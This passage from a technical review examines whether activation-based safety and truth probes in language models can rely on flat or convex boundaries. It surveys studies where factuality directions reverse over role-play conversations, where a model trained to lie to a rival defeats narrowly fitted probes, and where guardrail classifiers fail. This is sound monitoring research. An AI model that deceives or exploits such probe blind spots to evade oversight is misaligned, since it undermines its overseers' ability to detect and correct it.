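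Such a feature is still linear in a weaker sense, since the circle lies in a plane within activation space. A flat boundary can also separate a class from the rest of the circle if that class is a single arc. For example, a line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because the segment from Monday to Wednesday crosses the one from Tuesday to Thursday. If a model represented some aspect of safety in a circle, the shape of the boundary would depend on which parts of the circle were safe. Engels and colleagues did not look for a circular safety feature.

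It is also unclear whether the points between the days represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that phrases about early or late times of day shift the representation towards the previous or next day, which suggests a continuous circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that explicit clock times shift the representation by at most 6.3° in Llama-3.1-8B, where neighboring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. Activations from tens of thousands of web page excerpts formed seven clusters with gaps between them.

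When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle in an early layer, the model's behavior changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if it were switching between seven states. This matters for convexity because a convex safe region has to contain every point between two safe states. If ordinary text never produces activations at those points, data from ordinary text can't establish whether they are safe, but steering can still push the model into them.

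## The view that no fixed region is safe because meaning shifts with context

Whether the safe region is a half-space, a polytope or a curved region, any activation inside it counts as safe no matter who is asking or what came earlier in the conversation. One objection is that the facts that make a request safe may never reach the model. Another is that even when they do, the same direction in activation space may mean different things in different contexts.

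### Intent and authorization

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes the correct label for a request as

H = h(T, I, C)

On this view, whether a request is labeled harmful or harmless depends on the combination of its text, the intent behind it, and the context of use, including the person's role, target and authorization. Two requests with the same text can therefore have different labels.

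Schwarz gives the example of one person who analyzes malware during an authorized incident response and another who adapts it for unauthorized use. If both paste the same code and ask how it survives a restart, the model receives the same tokens and computes the same activations at every layer. The same point is then safe in one case and unsafe in the other, so no region of any shape can classify both requests correctly. If 95 of every 100 people who send this text are authorized, a detector that allows it makes 5 mistakes, and no rule based only on the activations can do better.

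This argument is sound, but the same limit applies without any geometry, to a second model that checks the conversation or a person who sees only the text. Asking users to state their authorization doesn't remove the limit, because an attacker can write the same sentence. The activations can represent the claim, but not whether it is true.

A developer can respond by redefining "safe" to mean that the model should answer this text, given everyone who is likely to send it. The label would then depend only on T, and a fixed region might exist. Alternatively, the developer could verify some accounts and use a more permissive boundary for them, choosing between two regions based on a fact from outside activation space. Schwarz's matched-pair experiments test a milder case, in which the text itself shows whether the requested action is harmful.

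### A factuality direction that reverses on opposite day

The second objection concerns context in the model's input. Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this objection at Google DeepMind, mostly on the open chat model Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They studied directions for factuality and ethics, not for harmful requests or refusal, so their results apply to safety detectors only by analogy.

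The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became correct. This balance keeps a probe from treating "Yes" as a sign of truth. They gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones. The labels therefore describe answers the researchers supplied, whether or not Gemma would have chosen them.

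To measure how well a direction works in a given context, they use a margin score:

margin = Σ over questions [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the correct answer to question q, and a⁻ is the wrong one. If the correct answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative margin means the probe overall scores wrong answers as more factual than correct ones.

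A fixed threshold can fail even when the margin stays the same. If a conversation lowers the scores of both the correct and incorrect answers by 4, the correct answer may fall below the threshold. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that context noticeably changed a sentence's position along truth directions, even when the context had no bearing on the sentence's truth.

In the first test, the user declared that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed, including the answer that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. Without this short exchange, the probe separated factual from non-factual answers cleanly. The gap between them shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples. The ethics direction reversed too, and both reversals also appeared in Qwen3 14B, though less cleanly.

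On its own, this result is not very worrying for probes. In the training data, the factual answer was always also the answer the model was supposed to give, so the regression could not separate the two. Lampinen and colleagues suspected this, so they refitted the direction on questions with and without the opposite-day exchange to find one that tracks factuality in both cases.

### Conversations that reverse the refitted direction

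The researchers then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

The refitted direction still worked for generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. But for questions about the topic of the conversation, the margin became negative. After the first conversation, for example, the probe tended to score claims of conscious experience as more factual than denials. Gemma's own answers changed similarly. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

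| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

The generic questions were stable partly because the researchers chose a layer where the probe still classified such questions well in these conversations. But the reversal on topical questions was fairly consistent across the layers where the probe worked at all.

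The difference between the two kinds of questions makes the problem harder to fix. Opposite day acts like a single switch, which a detector could look for. The chakras conversation reversed some questions and left others alone, so a correction would have to determine which topics the conversation affects.

Several variations suggest that the role the model plays matters more than the content it has read:

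- When Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation, the reversal was similar.
- In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker.
- A science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun had almost no effect. A story about a language model becoming conscious had somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations.
- After the chakras conversation, the researchers added a turn in which the model criticizes its earlier answers. The margin partly recovered but did not become positive.

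The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change.

The effect of steering can also reverse. To test this, the researchers fitted a different direction, at the token just before the answer, that predicts whether "Yes" is correct. Adding it made Gemma answer "Yes" to chakras questions more often when there was no earlier text, but "No" more often after the chakras conversation. For the consciousness questions, the edit had a similar effect in both contexts. So a developer can't assume that an edit tested on short prompts will have the same effect fifteen turns later. But the experiment doesn't show that the factuality direction controls the answers, since it used another direction at another token.

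This is good evidence that a direction can reverse within one conversation. It is unclear how often this happens, because the study covers only a few conversations and the researchers deliberately chose dramatic ones.

### Context as the second variable in an XOR pattern

These reversals follow the XOR pattern from the introduction. Let x be positive if an answer fits the role the model is playing, and let y be positive if that role agrees with the facts on this topic. An answer is factual when x and y have the same sign. A probe trained only where y is positive can use x alone, but its ranking then reverses where y is negative. No line in the (x, y) plane separates factual from non-factual answers in both contexts. As in the four-point version, a convex strip can still isolate the factual answers if the activations fall into four tight clusters, but not if they fill the four quadrants.

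Adding a third coordinate for the combination, z = xy, makes the classes linearly separable again. The last column of this table shows the score from a difference-in-means direction fitted only in the ordinary context.

| Answer | x | y | z = xy | Score 2x + 2z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, ordinary context | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| False, ordinary context | −1 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Factual, reversed context | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
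| False, reversed context | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The plane z = 0 separates all four rows, but the fitted direction doesn't separate the last two. It mixes x and z because they are identical in its training data. Fitting the direction on all four rows gives a difference in means of (0, 0, 2), so the score depends only on z. A probe can therefore fail in a new context even when some hyperplane works in both contexts.

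How badly the probe fails depends on which coordinate the model represents more strongly. If x varies much more than z, the probe relies on x and its ranking reverses, but if z varies more, the probe still works. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses an earlier finding that XORs of features are often linearly readable in language models. In the toy network it analyzes, reading an XOR takes much larger weights than reading an original feature, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights tends to find the original feature. The penalty therefore helps if the original feature is factuality and hurts if it is "fits the role".

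### Fitting a probe in both contexts

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tested this explanation in a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. Training with rewards produced a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to the rival in every test.

Jayabahu trained one linear probe for the true bit on ally trials alone and another on both ally and rival trials. On new rival trials, the first had an AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer, and the second had 1.000. The true bit and the required answer are the same on ally trials and opposite on rival trials, so the first probe's AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is also an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model hid the truth.

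A second experiment shows that an apparent reversal can come from the probe rather than the model. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, using 14 different wordings. New probes, each trained on the ally trials for one wording, had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival trials. A single probe trained under another wording and left unchanged scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the rival trials for all 14. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986, although both classified the ally trials perfectly.

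More varied data provide similar evidence. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of true and false statements, including empirical, logical and ethical ones. The probes transferred well among these five kinds but scored only about 0.55 on two others. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement is the unexpected one. A single probe trained on all the data worked well on every kind.

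Lampinen and colleagues' results therefore rule out the directions they fitted, but not every fixed hyperplane. To rule out every one, they would have had to train on topical questions both inside and outside the conversations and show that no hyperplane fits both. They did not run this test, and the results from Jayabahu and from Ying and colleagues suggest that a hyperplane fitting both might well exist.

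This is only moderately reassuring for someone building a detector. Jayabahu's second probe needed labeled examples of the model deceiving a rival, which a developer may not have before the first incident. It also had about twice as many training examples, and it may have just read a copy of the bit from the prompt. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on that task could still recover it in the deeper layers. But probes trained with the stated bit scored as low as 0.282 on the new task, so fitting them in two contexts did not make them reliable in a third.

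A refitted probe may also succeed just by picking up on the user's wording. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) trained probes to detect questions that lack the information needed to answer them. In three of four models, probes trained on single questions performed at or below chance in the middle and late layers when the information arrived over several turns. Probes trained on the conversations reached AUROCs of 0.925 to 0.935, but a classifier given only the user's words did just as well.

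A direction may be of little use for steering even if it classifies statements correctly in every tested context. Adding Jayabahu's second direction to the reward-trained Gemma model produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000 rival trials. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, steering along the general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along directions for individual kinds of truth increased it.

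### Where in the network the reversal happens

If directions reverse only in some layers, a detector could read an earlier layer. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, followed up on Lampinen and colleagues' study by comparing factuality directions in Llama-3.1-8B under instructions to be honest and instructions to lie. Once true and false statements had separated, the two directions were roughly parallel, but they then became perpendicular and finally almost opposite in the late layers. This happened with many wordings of the instruction, and also when the model had to describe left and right from another person's position.

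Yang and colleagues then ran the model with honest instructions but replaced the outputs of a few attention components in the middle layers with their averages from lying runs. This shifted the model's answers towards lying and rotated the factuality direction. They conclude that the lying and the rotation share a cause, not that one produces the other.

Other results favor the middle layers. On rival trials, Jayabahu's ally-only probes could still read the true bit in earlier layers, even where they failed at the end of the network. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the angle between truth directions with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. In four models, the directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle, though never identical. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training turned the direction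 more than passages that agreed with it. Probes on very early layers don't help because they mostly detect whether a sentence is negated, according to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026).

Lampinen and colleagues found no such safe layer for their conversations. The reversal appeared about as soon as factuality became readable, roughly a third of the way through the network. The results may differ because a model told to lie has to work out the true answer first, while a model deep in a role can produce the role's answer directly. This is only a guess, since the studies also used different models and prompts.

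### Playing a role without changing what counts as true

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play rather than a change in what the model believes. If they are right, some direction should still track the facts while the model plays a character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found something close to this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters, including historical figures such as Darwin, and trained a truth probe on ordinary statements without any role. They tested the probe on false claims that the character would have believed, for example that light waves travel through an invisible aether.

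When a system prompt described the character, the model always identified as that character, but the probe still rated the character's outdated beliefs about as false as other false claims. Additional training on in-character answers raised the scores of these beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The role did have some effect, since these beliefs consistently scored higher than false claims the character would have rejected.

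So in this case a fixed boundary mostly still worked after the role changed. The result may differ from the chakras conversation because the prompt named Darwin, whereas in that conversation the model gradually adopted a position. The persona drift that Lu and colleagues observed was also gradual. The choice of token may matter too. Sturgeon and colleagues read the activation at the end of a complete statement, while Lampinen and colleagues read it at a bare "Yes" or "No". A "Yes" has hardly any content of its own, so its activation may mostly reflect whether that answer fits the conversation.

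### Boundaries that depend on context

A detector could use a different boundary in each context instead of one direction everywhere. In the XOR example, it would require x > 0 when y is positive and x < 0 when y is negative. Because y is a coordinate of the activation, this rule still describes a fixed region of activation space, made up of two opposite quarters. Context rules out every fixed region, whatever its shape, only if the activation the detector reads lacks the relevant information.

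A single activation can lack the context needed to tell safe from unsafe behavior even when that context is in the prompt. An activation belongs to one token at one layer, and facts from earlier in the conversation may remain in the activations of earlier tokens until a later attention step retrieves them. A region in the combined space of several tokens or layers might therefore separate safe from unsafe behavior where a region for a single activation does not.

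Each token that can be the model's most likely next token has a fixed region of last-layer activations that make it so. Models such as Llama rescale the final activation and score each token in the vocabulary by taking the activation's dot product with a fixed vector for that token. "No" is the most likely next token when its score is higher than every other token's. Each of these comparisons defines a half-space, so the activations that lead to "No" form a convex polytope, whatever the conversation was about. But "No" is a safe answer to "Can I take twice the prescribed dose?" and a dangerous one to "Is it risky to take twice the prescribed dose?" A region of safe answers has to separate these two cases, which is possible only if the final activation still contains enough information about the question.

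## Whether flat and convex shapes fit the data

If a hyperplane separates the safe and unsafe activations in a sample, this may be strong evidence for a flat boundary or no evidence at all, depending mainly on how many examples there are compared with the number of dimensions.

### What a perfect separation proves

In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many of the possible labelings of a sample a hyperplane can separate. His theorem concerns N points in d dimensions in general position, which means that no point lies on the line, plane or larger flat space through d or fewer of the others. Activations usually meet this condition, since even similar prompts produce slightly different vectors. There are 2ᴺ ways to label the points as safe or unsafe, and a hyperplane can separate

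2 Σₖ₌₀ᵈ C(N − 1, k)

of them, where C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N − 1. As a fraction of all labelings, this is the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. In the plane, d is 2:

| Points | Possible labelings | Separable by a line |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 92 |

A line can separate four points at the corners of a square under every labeling except the two XOR labelings. In general, a hyperplane in d dimensions can separate up to d + 1 points under every labeling, and 2(d + 1) points under exactly half of them. The first claim holds because a hyperplane has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the entries of w and the offset b. With at most d + 1 points, we can choose these numbers so that wᵀh + b equals −1 for every safe point and 1 for every unsafe one.

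Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a sample of 200 prompts is far below the limit of 4,097. Some hyperplane separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, but a separating hyperplane would also exist if the labels were assigned at random. The fraction of labelings that are separable drops abruptly around 8,194 prompts, where it is one half. Nearly every labeling is separable at 7,500 prompts, and almost none is at 9,000.

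A linearly separable sample can't refute convexity either. The convex hulls of its safe and unsafe points don't overlap, so the safe region will look convex whatever its true shape.

### Held-out data, margins and shuffled labels

A hyperplane fitted to random labels fails on new prompts, because nothing connects the new labels to the old ones. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, for example, Hai and Li (2026) trained linear probes to tell which of two demographic groups a sentence refers to. In one version of the data, 70% of the sentences mentioned neither group, and they labeled these at random. The probes ranked their training sentences almost perfectly, but with 300 sentences in the dataset, their AUROC on held-out sentences was only 0.67 to 0.73.

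Researchers can also assign random labels and rerun the whole procedure. If the probe still beats chance on held-out data, the procedure is flawed. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, did this for probes that detect false answers. The AUROC was 0.500 ± 0.003 with random labels, compared with 0.952 with the real ones. Hai and Li instead replaced the activations with noise. The AUROC averaged close to 0.5 but varied more than the standard formula predicts. Treating five splits of one dataset as independent experiments would have produced a false discovery in 22% to 37% of cases, rather than the intended 5%.

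The margin, the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest point, is a further check. With points at (0, 0), (1, 0.01) and (2, 0), a line can have a margin of about 0.5 if only the left point is safe. If only the middle point is safe, the best line is y = 0.005, which has a margin of 0.005, so a slight shift in any point could put it on the wrong side. However, small samples in many dimensions can allow fairly wide margins even for random labels, so it is more useful to compare the margin with the one for shuffled labels on the same points.

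All of these checks can succeed even if the probe only detects wording. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) used 108 messages, each written in three forms: as a statement, as a question, and as a question followed by "Yes". The study averaged the activations for each form in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and assigned each held-out prompt to the form with the nearest average. This rule's boundaries are flat, because the points equally far from two averages form a hyperplane. At each of the 64 layers, including the first, the rule identified the form of at least 323 of the 324 prompts.

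The decision to refuse took much longer to emerge. A difference-in-means direction for refusal first passed an AUROC of 0.95 at layer 31 and reached 0.996 to 0.998 in layers 50 to 55. Xu and colleagues also copied the activations of the last two tokens from one form of a message into another. Up to layer 24, this closed at most 3% of the gap between the model's scores for its first output token. In layers 51 to 60 it closed 87% to 89% in the 13 main cases. (The early copies may have failed partly because later layers could still fetch the original wording from other tokens.)

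A probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts in the first layers may be detecting a question mark. Testing on held-out prompts won't reveal this if the harmful and harmless prompts there differ in form in the same way. Llorente-Saguer had to strip final punctuation from the harmful-intent data because of this problem.

### Curved probes on WildGuardMix

If the true boundary is flat, a probe that can bend should do no better on new data than one that cannot. Oldfield and colleagues tested this with truncated polynomial classifiers, which add higher powers to a linear probe:

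s = b + wᵀz + Σₖ₌₂⁵ Σᵣ₌₁⁶⁴ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣᵀz)ᵏ

Here z is the prompt's average activation. Each extra term takes the dot product of z with a learned direction u, raises it to the power k, and multiplies it by a weight λ. Two squared terms are enough for the XOR pattern, because xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², and xy is positive exactly when x and y have the same sign.

The researchers trained the classifier in stages, fitting and freezing the linear terms first, then the squared terms, and so on up to the fifth power. Stopping after the first stage gives an ordinary linear probe, so any improvement from the later stages comes from curvature.

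The data were about 87,000 labeled prompts from WildGuardMix, many of them adversarial. The researchers used 80% for training and the rest for validation, and kept a separate test set of 1,700 prompts. With about 69,000 training prompts and 5,376 dimensions in the largest Gemma 3 model, this is well beyond the range where a hyperplane can separate arbitrary labels. These are the F1 scores, in percent, averaged over five training runs:

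| Model | Validation: linear | Validation: fifth order | Test: linear | Test: fifth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B (base model) | 95.77 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 84.48 |

Curvature helped on every model, but by at most 1.35 points on the test set. MLPs of the same size did slightly worse than the polynomials. The gains from curvature were much smaller than the six points of accuracy by which an MLP beat the Safety Polytope on Llama2.

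The validation scores support a curved boundary more strongly. On Qwen3 and Llama, the fifth-order classifier closed more than 40% of the gap between the linear probe and a perfect score, so data that closely resemble the training set seem to have some curved structure. Most of that advantage disappears on the test set, where both kinds of probe lose 9 to 13 points. Whatever causes this loss affects the scores far more than the shape of the boundary does.

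The choice of layer can also matter more. The table shows Llama at layer 16, one of two layers the researchers considered in this comparison. When they tried six layers, both probes had their best validation score at layer 12, where the linear probe scored 84.62 on the test set and the polynomial probe scored 84.78. The polynomial probe's advantage was therefore only 0.16 points, down from 1.24 at layer 16.

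The gain was larger for some kinds of harm. At layer 40 of Gemma, the fifth-order classifier was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on private information about individuals and on social stereotypes, although its overall F1 was only 1.6 points higher. These two categories may need a curved boundary, but some of the difference could be chance. The test set has 1,700 prompts in 14 categories, so an average category has at most about 120 prompts, and 10 points correspond to about a dozen. These were also the largest of 14 differences, and chance can inflate the largest ones.

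The linear probe's flat boundary probably explains few of its errors, since a classifier with 1.4 million parameters makes nearly as many mistakes as one with 5,377. Averaging over tokens may have removed the relevant information, or the labels in the test set may follow a slightly different standard.

### Hallucinated and factual answers

Lee, Seo and Lim found even less benefit from a curved boundary. They gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters ready-made answers, some factual and some hallucinated (false or unsupported), and read the activation at the last token. The three datasets each contained 4,135 to 20,000 examples. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC of an MLP with 256 hidden units was within 0.002 of a linear probe's, and both averaged 0.952.

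The best flat boundary was not perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, which alone had an average AUROC of 0.834. To see how this can happen, suppose y is random noise between −5 and 5, and x is the same noise plus 1 if the answer is false. The class means differ only in x, so the difference-in-means direction measures only x, which is mostly noise. The direction (1, −1) measures x − y, which is 1 for every false answer and 0 for every factual one. A poor result for a difference in means is therefore not evidence that the boundary is curved.

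Correcting for correlated noise requires an estimate of how thousands of coordinates vary together, which is difficult with a few thousand examples. Shrinkage linear discriminant analysis, a method designed for this problem, raised the AUROC to 0.920. This closed 73% of the gap to the best linear probe while keeping the boundary flat.

Lee, Seo and Lim also removed the difference-in-means direction from the activations, and linear detection fell to chance, with an AUROC of 0.499. The method nearly guarantees this result, though they take it as evidence that the direction is necessary. Removing the direction gives both classes the same average along every direction, which leaves a linear probe with almost nothing to use. A curved or many-sided boundary could still separate the classes, as in the square example from the introduction. Boxo and Yoo could keep finding new directions for deception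 because they removed the direction of a fitted probe, which can leave much of the difference in averages intact.

The comparison with the MLP is better evidence, but it supports a separate flat boundary for each model and dataset. The difference-in-means directions for different datasets had a cosine similarity of about 0.12, compared with 0.85 for two halves of the same dataset. One hyperplane might still work for all three datasets, because a probe can add nearly perpendicular directions together. In a small pilot, the direction computed from ready-made answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on answers the model wrote itself. Lee, Seo and Lim also cite earlier work by Liang and Wang in which MLPs beat linear probes at detecting hallucinations token by token in freely written text.

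### Bias probes with few examples

In Hai and Li's experiments, curved probes usually did worse than flat ones. They tested four sizes of GPT-2, BERT (an older model that encodes text) and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on sentences about gender, race, religion and age. Each dataset had 300 sentences, of which 10%, 30% or all mentioned a group. Across the 72 combinations of model and dataset, the median difference from the linear probe's AUROC was −0.015 for an MLP and −0.068 for a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which can draw almost any smooth boundary. The MLP beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in four combinations, three of them on BERT, and the support vector machine did so in none.

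Many of these tests left little room for improvement. When every sentence mentioned a group, the linear probe's AUROC was already about 1. When only 30% did, there was a ceiling that no boundary could overcome. To see why, pick one sentence from each class. With probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, neither mentions a group, and the probe can only guess which is which. In the remaining 51% of cases, an excellent probe ranks them correctly, because it gives unmarked sentences a score between those of the two groups. The highest possible AUROC is therefore 0.51 + 0.49/2 = 0.755. In general, if a fraction α of the sentences mention a group, and the activations form bell-shaped clusters with equal spread whose centers are s apart, the ceiling is

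α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is in units of the clusters' spread.

This formula assumes clusters whose best boundary is flat, so the theory cannot show that the boundary between real activations is flat. The 72 experiments show that curved probes are a poor choice with 300 examples. That could be true even if the real boundary were curved, because a flexible probe may fit the noise in a small sample instead of the curve.

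Hai and Li also simulated classes on the surface of a sphere. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.933, and a detector that was given the exact sphere and measured distances along its surface had 0.934, so data on a curved surface do not necessarily need a curved boundary.

### Why the comparisons differ

The three sets of experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Data | Number of examples | Curved compared with flat |
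|---|---|---|---|
| Oldfield and colleagues | Varied prompts, many adversarial | about 69,000 for training | F1 higher by 0.04 to 1.35 points |
| Lee, Seo and Lim | Paired factual and false answers | 4,135 to 20,000 | AUROC within 0.002 |
| Hai and Li | Paired sentences, with or without neutral ones | 300 | Median AUROC lower by 0.015 (MLP) or 0.068 (kernel) |

Sample size probably explains much of the pattern. A curved boundary needs many more parameters than a flat one, and 300 sentences are too few to determine them. Oldfield and colleagues expect their polynomials to need stronger safeguards against overfitting when data are scarce.

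Paired data also favor a flat boundary. If the safe and unsafe activations each follow a normal distribution, the best boundary is a quadratic surface whose curvature comes from the term

½ hᵀ(Σₛ⁻¹ − Σᵤ⁻¹)h,

where Σₛ and Σᵤ describe how the safe and unsafe activations vary. When the two classes vary in the same way, this term is zero and the boundary is flat. Pairing tends to produce this, because both classes then cover the same topics in similar wording. On TruthfulQA, Lee, Seo and Lim found that the amounts of variation along the main directions were almost the same for factual and false answers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98.

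Adversarial prompts may be harder to classify with a flat boundary than with a curved one. An attacker can put a harmful request inside a story, so a fictional setting may make one mention of a weapon less worrying and another more worrying. A linear probe gives the fictional setting the same weight every time, while a polynomial probe can let its effect depend on the rest of the prompt.

These explanations are plausible, but none of the three studies tests them separately. One could test the effect of sample size by training both kinds of probe on larger and larger subsets of WildGuardMix. One could test the effect of pairing by rewriting the harmless prompts to match the harmful ones.

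### Boxes around harmful activations

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tested a convex shape directly in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. They trained BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B to classify text as harmful or benign. Each classifier computes wᵀx + b from the last layer's activation x, converts the result to a score between 0 and 1, and flags the text if the score is above a threshold. They then drew a box around the activations of known harmful texts and checked whether the classifier flags every point in it.

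A box in 4,096 dimensions has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ corners, but there is no need to check them all. If coordinate i ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest value of wᵀx + b in the box is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

because each coordinate can take its worst value independently of the others. If the classifier flags this worst point, it flags the whole box.

Suppose three harmful texts have the activations (1, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 2), so the box runs from 1 to 3 in x and from 0 to 2 in y. Let w = (1, −1) and b = 0.5, and let the classifier flag anything that scores above zero. The three texts score 0.5, 3.5 and 1.5, so it flags all of them. But the lowest score in the box is z_min = min(1, 3) + min(0, −2) + 0.5 = −0.5, at the corner (1, 2). The classifier would classify that corner as benign, although none of the three texts has that activation.

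In the experiment, every box contained points that the classifier classifies as benign. This was true for all three models, both with single boxes and with sets of smaller boxes around clusters of similar activations.

Such points are almost inevitable in thousands of dimensions. Suppose all 4,096 coordinates vary independently, contribute equally to the score, and range over four standard deviations on either side of their average. At the worst corner of the box, every coordinate takes its worst value at once, so the score is 256 standard deviations below its average. No realistic text would score nearly that low. Kezins and colleagues cannot turn a point in the box back into text, so they cannot show that any prompt would produce it.

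They did find real failures among the texts used to build the boxes. The Llama classifier's lowest score for a known harmful text was 0.003, far below its threshold of 0.80. This matters more than the empty corners, because any convex region that includes this text contains a point that the classifier labels benign. The box is also unnecessary for finding failures, because the lowest value of wᵀx + b over a convex hull always occurs at one of the original points. Running the classifier on the sample is therefore enough to check the tightest convex enclosure.

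The boxes also missed many harmful texts. The researchers built them from 9,900 harmful texts in ToxiGen and tested them on 100 others. For Llama, a single box contained only 23% of the held-out harmful activations, with a precision of 89%. Using several smaller boxes raised this share to at most 28% and lowered precision to about 64%. Kezins and colleagues conclude that Llama's harmful activations are too dispersed for a convex enclosure.

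The 23% is weaker evidence against convexity than it seems. A new activation is outside the box if any coordinate is higher or lower than in all 9,900 earlier examples. The chance of this is 2/9,901, or about 0.02%, for any one coordinate. With 4,096 independent coordinates, only about 44% of new activations would fall inside, even if they came from the same distribution and the true region were a box. The researchers also fitted the box's axes to the same sample, which probably lowers this share further because it makes the box too narrow along some axes. With 768 coordinates, as in the standard version of GPT-2, the expected share is 86%, and the box for GPT-2 contained 83%. Most of the difference between the two models may therefore come from the number of dimensions.

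Low recall means a box is too small. Harmless activations inside the convex hull of the harmful ones would be evidence against convexity, but a box cannot reliably show that they are inside the hull, because the box is larger than the hull.

The researchers also modeled the harmful activations as a mixture of normal distributions. Under this mixture, the Llama classifier would flag only 80% of harmful activations, yet it flagged all 100 harmful texts in the test set. Real failures are probably too rare to explain this gap, so the fitted mixture likely includes many activations that harmful texts don't produce.

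The Safety Polytope encloses the safe activations and does not require the region around them to be convex, so a clear failure to enclose the harmful activations would still be compatible with it.

### Measuring convexity along lines and paths

In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) measure convexity without fitting a shape. They take two inputs that a network puts in the same class, mark ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activations at some layer, and run the rest of the network from each point. The Euclidean convexity score is the share of these points that the network puts in that same class, averaged over many pairs.

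In the XOR pattern, for example, the line from (3, 1) to (−1, −3) starts and ends in safe quarters but crosses an unsafe one. Of ten points evenly spaced between the ends, only the first two and the last two are safe, so this pair scores 0.4. In a convex region, every pair would score 1.

Points on such a line may not correspond to any real input, just like the corners of a box. Tětková and colleagues therefore also use a graph score that involves only real activations. They connect each activation to its ten nearest neighbors, find the shortest path between two members of a class, and count how many of the activations in between belong to the same class. A crescent-shaped region can have a high graph score and a low Euclidean one, because the paths follow the crescent while the straight lines leave it.

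Researchers found approximate convexity in networks for images, audio, human movement, text and medical images. Fine-tuning generally increased it. After fine-tuning, networks also tended to be better at recognizing the classes whose regions had been more convex beforehand. Convexity scores are hard to compare across domains because they depend on the number of classes and examples, so the researchers used randomly assigned classes as a baseline.

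The Euclidean result is guaranteed at the last layer, for the same reason that the activations leading to a given next token form a convex polytope. The guardrail classifiers that Kezins and colleagues tested have a single score, so the region they classify as harmful is a half-space, even if actually harmful texts lie on both sides of the boundary. Only earlier layers, or labels that don't come from the network itself, can provide evidence about convexity.

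None of these experiments involved safety, and it is not obvious whether their results support or count against a convex safe region. Tětková and colleagues start from a hypothesis in cognitive science that people represent natural concepts, the kind that have everyday words, as convex regions. "Violence" and "fraud" might be such concepts, but "safe" is closer to the absence of every kind of harm. The region that remains after excluding every harm is convex if each kind of harm fills a half-space, as the argument for the polytope assumes, but not if each fills a bounded region or a narrow cone.

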